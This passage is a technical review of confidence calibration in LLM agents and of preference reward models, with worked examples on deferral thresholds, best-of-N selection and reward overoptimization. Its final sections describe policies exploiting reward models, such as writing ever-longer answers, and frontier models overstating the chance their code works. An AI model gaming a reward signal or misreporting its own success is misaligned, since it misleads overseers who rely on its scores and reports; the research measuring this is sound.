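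The researchers tested the rule on three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the product of the token probabilities in each call as p. At a threshold of 0.1, the agents scored between 0.23 and 0.35 per query. At 0.9, they scored between −0.32 and −1.53, while an agent that never called a tool would have scored zero. The proposed repair, MICE, decodes rough versions of the call from the model's earlier layers and trains a small classifier on how closely they resemble the final call. It prevented the negative scores, but the agents still scored only 0.01 to 0.02 per query at the high threshold, so MICE probably helped there mainly by stopping most of the calls.

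An agent deciding whether to ask for help must account for the loss from asking and the chance that the helper is wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, review the standard rule, which is to hand over when the agent's expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, asking adds 0.2, and the agent has a 60% chance of being right. If it answers by itself, its expected loss is 0.4. With a helper who is right 95% of the time, the expected loss from handing over is 0.25, so the agent should ask. If the helper is right only 70% of the time, that loss rises to 0.5 and the agent should answer by itself.

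A confidence of 0.6 does not indicate whether a search would find anything useful or whether a mistake can be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong recipient. An agent that uses one threshold for every action ignores these differences, even if its confidence is calibrated.

### Three sources for the number

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any model, but the scores tend to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it tested, and suggests that this is because agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The scores helped to rank the agent's attempts, but according to the paper, they should not be read as probabilities without recalibration.

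Token probabilities don't depend on what the model writes about itself, but they measure how likely a string of words is, which was also a weakness of SayCan's language score. Many companies also hide them. A run with several turns needs a rule for combining the probabilities across turns. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested such rules on simulated customer service. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the sequence probability of the first turn predicted success with an AUROC of 0.23, while the average over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73. For GPT-4o mini on the same tasks, the first turn did better than the average, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.38.

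A third approach is to run the agent several times and measure how often the runs agree. This multiplies the compute, and it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) resampled the tool calls of two closed frontier models and got the identical call 94–96% of the time. For these models, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for two models whose calls varied more.

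Bouchard and Chauhan were more positive about agreement, which was often the best of the three sources across five models and four sets of tasks. The model's own assessment was usually the best of those that needed little computation. They compared whole runs instead of single calls, sampled with some randomness, and mostly used smaller models, all of which leave more variation to measure. None of the three sources was reliable for every model and task.

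### Confidence with search and with code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools make a model's stated confidence better or worse. They used Qwen2.5-3B in three settings: without a tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning had trained the model to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings, so lower values are better.

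| Test and tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training | Accuracy in the three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% |
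| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% |

Using search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while using code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and passages that share words with the question can look like support for an answer. The model may also become more confident just because it searched, whatever it found.

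This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, because the subject changed along with the tool. The improvement with code is also modest. A model that states a confidence of 0.868 on wrong answers to AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, would still pass a threshold of 0.8 on many of them.

Higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't prove that calibration got worse either, because search made the model right more often. On Natural Questions without search, the model was right 15.5% of the time and stated a confidence of about 0.88 when wrong. If it was at least as confident when right, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72. After training with search, its ECE was 0.528, so its calibration had probably improved. On HotpotQA, the same comparison gives about 0.67 without search and 0.70 with it, a slight worsening.

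Other evidence on search is mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search helped on economic and sports questions but was often neutral or harmful on politics, science and technology. It also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

### Training for accuracy and calibration together

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent only for correct answers, so stating 100% every time costs it nothing. An existing method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

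reward = y − λ(q − y)²

With any positive λ, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. But at λ = 1, this expected reward is only p². Raising p on a hard question from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected reward, compared with 0.2 under a reward for accuracy alone. The agent therefore has little incentive to attempt hard questions, and it can safely give a wrong answer with zero confidence instead.

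Xuan and colleagues proposed a reward called MSCR that keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

- a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is at least 1;
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is at most 0.

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the agent still does best by stating p, and its expected reward is p + βp², so the full incentive for accuracy remains. If they differ, the agent does best by stating something other than p. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B with search on HotpotQA.

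| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 27.4% | 0.699 | 0.599 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 24.3% | 0.148 | 0.902 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 28.5% | 0.329 | 0.651 |
| MSCR | 29.2% | 0.286 | 0.688 |

The full Brier penalty gave by far the best confidence scores, but on Natural Questions it also cut accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. MSCR improved calibration without that loss. On a set of factual questions unlike the training data, it lowered the ECE from 0.610 to 0.192. With code, it lowered the ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, so confidence on hard mathematics remained nearly useless as a probability.

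Some of the trained agents also appear to state almost only 0% or 100% confidence. For the 3B and 4B search agents trained with MSCR, the Brier score is within 0.003 of the ECE on all three test sets. The two measures match when confidence is always 0% or 100%, because every misjudged answer then adds the same amount to both. If so, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would barely change what the agent does, and there would be little point in setting the threshold by how serious a mistake would be.

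A later comparison was less favourable to MSCR. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retrained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on eight sets of questions. MSCR lowered the ECE from 0.518 to 0.300, but average accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.5%. The Brier penalty did better on both, with an ECE of 0.188 and an accuracy of 36.7%. Temperature scaling after training gave the lowest ECE, 0.151, but its Brier score of 0.249 was barely better than the 0.250 that stating 50% for every answer would have scored.

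Xu and colleagues also found that the best time to ask an agent for its confidence is after its last search, before it writes its answer. In all four models they compared, confidence stated then had a lower ECE than confidence stated after the answer. The later number seemed largely to follow the earlier one. Altering the model's internal state at the earlier number moved the later one about five times as much as altering it at the answer.

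Their own method trains both numbers and reached an ECE of 0.178 with an accuracy of 37.5%. However, its reward is proportional to the stated confidence, with a positive sign for correct answers and a negative sign for wrong ones. Confidence is clipped between 0.1 and 0.9, so an agent with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 0.9 or more. The reward trains the agent to separate likely answers from unlikely ones but gives it no incentive to state its actual chance of being right, so such an incentive can't explain the good average calibration.

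### Larger models

Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the contrast between search and code holds for larger ones. Larger models are overconfident about tasks that involve tools. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. When reviewing, the models could read files but not run tests.

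| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount whether or not the code worked, so it added no information about which code worked. Platt scaling of the original estimates lowered GPT's ECE to 0.01, but those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the rescaled ones can't have distinguished working code from broken code well.

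The researchers also asked for estimates during the work, which a rule for stopping early would need. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. A program that stopped the work when confidence dropped would have ended many runs that went on to succeed.

Mathematics gives a more extreme case. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities for these averaged 0.617, which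 implied about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time, but the ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only a few would have a better chance with the highest-rated ones. All 87 ratings were above 0.5, so an agent using that threshold would have attempted every problem.

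Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely. The standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, and the true figure should be larger because several of the solved problems shared a proof. The model also chose the problems for their high estimates, and this tends to select the most inflated estimates, so the gap might be smaller on problems someone else chose.

### Passing confidence from step to step

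A long task raises the question of how to combine the confidence of its steps. If ten steps are independent and each has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 0.95. For two steps with chances p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

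Lin and colleagues show that calibrating every step does not calibrate the whole task. Suppose each of two steps succeeds only if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 for each step is calibrated, but the product is 0.25, while the true chance that both steps succeed is 0.5. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the true chance is 0.

The product of an agent's step confidences is too low when the steps are positively correlated and too high when the agent is overconfident. Lin and colleagues measured both effects. In chains of four questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of their confidence scores. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence shifted the result by 0.468 and correlation by only 0.048. Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld,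 a simulated household where the agent had up to 50 steps to finish a chore. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave a 49% chance of 20 steps without an error, but the observed rate was 62%. For 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

The ALFWorld runs also show that confidence in a single step may give little warning of an error. Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.86 in that action. It later regained as good a position as before in 60% of these runs, but completed the chore in only 10%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps spent undoing the damage.

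At each step, the researchers also asked the agent to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared these estimates with the running product of step confidences and with a baseline, fitted to other runs, that used only the number of steps taken so far. The table gives calibration error over all steps, followed by AUROC.

| Estimate of overall success | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
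|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.650, 0.293 |
| Stated, after isotonic regression | 0.028, 0.588 | 0.008, 0.549 | below 0.001, 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084, 0.630 | 0.193, 0.732 | 0.093, 0.662 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.046, 0.562 | 0.021, 0.755 | 0.009, 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step count predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence, because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue. Llama's stated confidence was misleading, since it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Isotonic regression then replaced it with nearly the same number everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. On HotpotQA, the agent's own estimates ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, but the difference could be due to chance.

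Pooling all the steps also hides a change in Qwen3.5-9B's estimates, which were 0.12 too low in the first ten steps and 0.42 too high in the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered more of the HotpotQA questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248.

One proposed improvement is to estimate confidence from the whole run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run, such as how confidence changes between steps, and fit a logistic regression to runs with known outcomes. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On HLE, a harder test, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from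 lowering the confidence scores.

The features include the number of steps, so run length may explain some of the method's success. Lin and colleagues found that adding the final length of a run to their step-count baseline raised its AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645. That length is unknown until the run ends, so a method that relies on it can help decide whether to accept a result but not whether to stop a run early.

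Confidence can also disappear between steps. An agent might conclude that a customer is probably on an old tariff, then write "old tariff" in its notes, and every later step treats the guess as a fact. Several methods try to carry the doubt forward. SAUP adds up the uncertainty of the steps, giving more weight to critical ones. UProp samples alternative decisions to separate new uncertainty from what a step inherits. AUQ keeps confidence and explanations in the agent's memory and makes the agent reconsider when confidence is low. (Guarantees that cover every stage of a pipeline need other methods.)

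Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, argue that a single score isn't enough, because it doesn't record what the alternatives were. LProp passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a vector that summarizes the model's internal state. New evidence then changes the weights. In the simplest version, the new weight of candidate i is proportional to

old weight × exp(ρ_i)

where a trained network computes ρ_i from the evidence. If three candidates start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the evidence gives them −1, +1 and 0, their weights become 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09. The agent has changed its answer, which it could not have done from the bare number 0.6.

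In tests with two models and four sets of questions, LProp had the highest AUROC and the most accurate answers in all eight combinations, and it used the fewest tokens. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.704 for AUQ, the next best. But LProp learns from labelled examples, needs access to the model's internal states and can't add a new candidate along the way. The tests measured ranking and answer quality, not calibration. Lin and colleagues tested neither LProp nor the other propagation methods, so it is unknown whether any of them would beat the step count on a long task like ALFWorld.

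### Scoring an action with a second model

If the agent's own probabilities are hidden and its stated confidence is poor, another model can supply the score. In Zhao and colleagues' method, an open-weight model reads the same conversation, the description of the tool and the proposed action. The program then reads the probabilities that this second model assigns, in one of several ways. It can ask whether the action is correct and take the probability of "yes". It can also measure how likely each argument in the call is, and subtract how likely the argument would be without the user's request:

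score = log P(argument | request) − log P(argument | no request)

Suppose the second model gives the amount in a refund call a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it. The score is 0.18, so the request hardly supports that amount. An amount with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.001 scores 5.7, even though it is less likely in both cases.

On 139 difficult programming problems, a large second model's probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. With a smaller second model, the average advantage across five other datasets was only 0.022, although it was statistically significant. Part of the benefit comes from using a model's probabilities instead of its written confidence. On five of six datasets, a 32-billion-parameter model's probability of "yes" had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the same model's written confidence.

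Zhao and colleagues then returned the score to the agent with each tool result and let the agent decide what to do next. The success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8% on NL2BASH, where the agent turns requests into shell commands, and from 59.5% to 73.1% on AppWorld, where it operates simulated apps by writing Python.

The researchers repeated both tests with random numbers in place of the scores. On NL2BASH, agents succeeded 7.8 percentage points more often with the real scores than with random ones, so the content of the scores mattered. This differs from the behavior of the agents that adopted a classifier's label almost every time. On AppWorld, random numbers worked just as well as real scores, so the gain there can't have come from the information in the score. Faulty Python usually produces an error message that alerts the agent, but half of the wrong shell commands produced none. This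 fits the explanation for the contrast between search and code, but both of these tools run code, which suggests that the difference depends on whether errors are visible.

The second model's score is still not a probability. The scores for arguments are differences of logarithms and can exceed 1. In some tasks, the raw likelihood was even higher for wrong arguments than for correct ones, because the second model rated a common default value as more likely than the unusual one the user wanted. If a score ranks an agent's calls well, an operator can use it to send the least trustworthy tenth to a person. But to let refunds through only when they have at least a 90% chance of being correct, the operator first has to recalibrate the score on refund calls whose outcomes are known.

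## Preference reward models read as measures of quality

A reward model scores answers, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward for further training the language model, which is called the policy. The score is an unbounded number such as 3.2. A sigmoid can turn it into what looks like the probability that the answer is good, but the training data record only which of two answers people preferred.

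### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that the odds of a labeller preferring A to B are s_A / s_B. If labellers prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward model's score, gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

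where σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimizes the log-loss on the choices people made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the sigmoid of the score difference equals the share of labellers who prefer A, because log-loss is a proper scoring rule.

| Scores of A and B | Difference | Predicted chance that a labeller prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 and 1.2 | 2 | 0.88 |
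| 13.2 and 11.2 (10 added to both) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6.4 and 2.4 (both doubled) | 4 | 0.98 |

Adding 10 to the scores of both responses leaves the loss unchanged, so labellers' choices can't determine the zero point. Doubling both scores keeps the ranking but predicts that nearly all labellers will prefer A, which is overconfident if 88% do.

The sigmoid of a single score has no such meaning. A score of 3.2 has a sigmoid of 0.96, but subtracting 3.2 from every score lowers that to 0.5 without changing any predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

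### Preferred but not necessarily correct

When a preference reward model gives a prediction of 0.88 for answer A over answer B, that is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A, not the chance that A is correct. If both answers to a sum are wrong, 88% of labellers may still prefer the one with neater working.

A nearly even split among labellers is just as ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in quality multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a default tendency. With no default tendency, a true difference of 4 and attention of 0.05 give log-odds of 0.2, so 55% of labellers choose the better answer. A true difference of 0.2 with full attention also gives 55%. More labels of the same kind would make the 55% estimate more precise but couldn't distinguish a trivial difference from a serious error that few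 people notice.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 53% of labellers prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 108 times and B wins 135 times. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons, so B comes first even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. Xing constructs a similar case and also examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Those votes contain cycles that are larger than sampling noise would explain and that no single score per model can represent.

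### Where the scale matters

Best-of-N on one prompt needs only the order of the scores, but a fixed cut-off for accepting answers also needs a zero point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry scores for providing no trusted threshold of this kind. The zero point can also differ between prompts, because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. For example, a poem scored 3.2 may not answer its prompt better than a proof scored 1.2 answers its own.

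*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets labellers reject all the answers on offer. The reward model learns a rejection level for each prompt and scores answers relative to it, so zero marks the border of what labellers would accept. This makes a fixed cut-off meaningful, but it only shows whether labellers would accept an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

When a developer adds several rewards together, adding a constant to one of them doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank, but rescaling it can. Suppose answer A scores 3.2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while B scores 1.2 and 2.0. The totals are 3.7 and 3.2, so A wins. Doubling the safety scores changes the totals to 4.2 and 5.2, so B wins, even though the answers still rank the same on safety. Calibrating both reward models would set their scales, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight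 to give safety relative to helpfulness.

The scale of the scores also matters in reinforcement learning. The usual objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and score 3.2 and 1.2, then with β = 1 the policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 98%, which is the same effect as halving β. An overconfident reward model therefore weakens the penalty meant to keep the policy close to the original.

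### How well predicted preferences match choices

Preference probabilities look fairly well calibrated in recent tests, but most of these tests don't compare the probabilities with the shares of people who made each choice. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models on preferences labelled with AI feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 with every method tested. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

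An ECE below 0.1 is weak evidence here. The researchers count each pair in both orders, so the first answer is preferred in exactly half of the cases, and a reward model that always predicted 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. They had also discarded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

*WildReward* (2026), which learns from ordinary conversations with users, reports an average gap of less than 3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The paper fits Platt scaling on half of a benchmark and then measures the gap on the other half, so the result applies to new pairs that resemble those used for fitting.

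*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley–Terry reward models on prompts with four answers, one of them correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, perhaps because one small slip can make the whole answer wrong.

The formula printed in their paper divides each score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley–Terry scores have to be exponentiated first. For scores of 3.2 and 1.2, the printed formula gives 0.73 instead of 0.88, and adding 10 to both scores changes its result to 0.54. If the researchers computed the probabilities as printed, their calibration figures depend partly on each model's arbitrary zero point.

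*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test against people's actual disagreements. It trains a small ensemble of reward functions and uses the weighted share that scores response A above response B to predict the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, a single function that scores A higher predicts 100%, with a squared error of 0.16. An ensemble predicts the split exactly if it gives a weight of 0.6 to a function that scores A higher and 0.4 to one that scores B higher. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than the best possible single function.

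This comparison treats a single function's preference as all or nothing. A Bradley–Terry model could also predict 60%, from a score difference of 0.41, so the result doesn't show that its probabilities are miscalibrated. Best-of-N, however, discards information about how closely people are divided, because a program that keeps the higher-scoring option will choose A every time.

### Reward models that output a distribution

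Another approach is to predict a distribution of ratings for each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this by asking a language model for a rating from 1 to 9 and reading the probability of each digit. The chance that the chosen answer has the higher rating is then

P(chosen > rejected) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) × Σ_{t<s} p_rejected(t)

and training raises this probability for the pairs that people compared. A further step uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to move the probability towards ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, which gives the scale fixed reference points.

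Suppose answer A has an even chance of a 9 or a 3, while B is certain to get a 6. Both average 6. A program that requires a 90% chance of at least a 4 would accept B and reject A, but it couldn't apply that rule if it had only a single score for each answer. The researchers still rank answers by the weighted average, so A and B tie.

| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
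| Qwen2.5 without reward training | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 90.9% | 0.052 |

These figures concern the three quality levels rather than choices between answers, so the last model had the advantage of training on the kind of label used in the test. The table also has no Bradley–Terry model, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from predicting a distribution. In a separate ranking test, replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same model lowered performance by only 1.1% to 2.1%.

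### How picking the best answer breaks calibration

A developer can map reward scores to the probability that an answer is correct. These probabilities can be perfectly calibrated for single answers and still be wrong for answers selected by best-of-N.

Let half the prompts be easy and half hard. An answer scores 0.9 with a chance of 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.2 on hard ones, and all other answers score lower. Answers scored 0.9 are correct 99% of the time on easy prompts and 54% of the time on hard ones. Among single answers scored 0.9, 80% come from easy prompts, so the share that is correct is

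0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90

and the score is calibrated. Now the language model writes eight answers independently and the program keeps the best, choosing at random among ties. The winner scores 0.9 if at least one of the eight does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.2⁸, or almost 1, on an easy prompt and 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.832 on a hard one. Hard prompts therefore supply 0.832 / 1.832 = 45% of the winners scored 0.9, and the share of these winners that is correct is

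0.546 × 0.99 + 0.454 × 0.54 = 0.79

| Answers per prompt | Share of 0.9 winners from hard prompts | Share of 0.9 winners that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 27% | 87% |
| 4 | 37% | 82% |
| 8 | 45% | 79% |
| Very many | 50% | 76.5% |

Picking the best answer is still useful because it raises the share of hard prompts that get an answer scored 0.9 from 20% to 83%. But a program meant to release only answers that are at least 85% likely to be correct would release winners that are correct 79% of the time. Recalibrating on winners would fix this for N = 8, but the problem would return if someone changed N.

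The losing answers' scores supply the missing information about whether the prompt is easy or hard. If k of the eight answers score 0.9, the odds that the prompt is easy are 4^(2k−8) to 1. When only one answer scores 0.9, the prompt is almost certainly hard and the winner has a 54% chance of being correct. That chance rises to 76.5% when four answers score 0.9 and to 99% when seven do. A map that uses all eight scores can therefore stay calibrated after selection, but no single map that uses only the winning score can stay calibrated for every N.

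Random error in the scores adds to the problem, because the highest score tends to belong to an answer whose error happened to be positive. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this when a program measures K candidates and keeps the best. If the measurements have a standard deviation of σ, and a fraction h² of their variance reflects real differences, the winner's lead over the average candidate overstates its real lead by

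(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

on average, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 8, κ is 1.42. If half the variance is real, a winner that appears 1.42 standard deviations above average is really only 0.71 above it.

In this model a higher score still means a better answer on average, but that changes if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. For example, half of all answers might be correct, with scores normally distributed around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores are normally distributed around a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The higher-scoring of two answers is then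 correct 59% of the time, up from 50% for a single answer. But above a score of 5, wrong answers outnumber correct ones by almost 200 to 1, so with enough samples the highest-scoring answer is nearly always wrong.

One proposed fix is pessimistic selection, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score before comparing them. If one answer scores 3.2 with an uncertainty of 1.5 and another scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the program compares 1.7 with 2.2 and keeps the second. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives bounds that favour this approach in a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards.

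The uncertainty estimate often comes from disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, which the arbitrary zero point can also distort. Two models may agree about every preference but score the same answer 3.2 and 13.2, which looks like a large disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore penalizes its ensembles for scores far from zero. It found that no method of estimating uncertainty was best throughout, and it didn't test whether better estimates prevent bad selections.

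### Training a policy against the score

In the example with easy and hard prompts, best-of-8 changed the mix of prompts but left the 54% unchanged. Reinforcement learning can lower the 54%, because the policy learns to write answers unlike those the reward model was fitted on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any that people compared. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a general version of this point by constructing a prediction model that is accurate and calibrated on past data but recommends a treatment with none of the predicted benefit, because the model's predictions are wrong where it recommends that treatment.

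The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized against the smaller ones and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the score being optimized kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

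- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method (this β is not the penalty above). For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, without improving the gold score at a given distance.

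Gao and colleagues explain part of the gap by the kind of random error described above. But such error alone would never make the gold score fall, so they attribute the decline mainly to the shift to unfamiliar answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper didn't derive a law for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data.

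The most recent large experiment, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), uses verdicts instead of scores. Language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters judged creative writing. A judge read two stories by the current policy and answered A or B, and the policy then trained on that preference. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold reference.

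The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human stories. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of the eight the gap was clearly larger than the estimated sampling error. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version trained a worse policy.

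Some policies also declined during training. With a trained reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge at the same step. Since these judges output only A or B, a badly scaled score can't explain the decline. But moving further from the original model wasn't always harmful. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, the policy least restrained from doing so got the highest reference rating.

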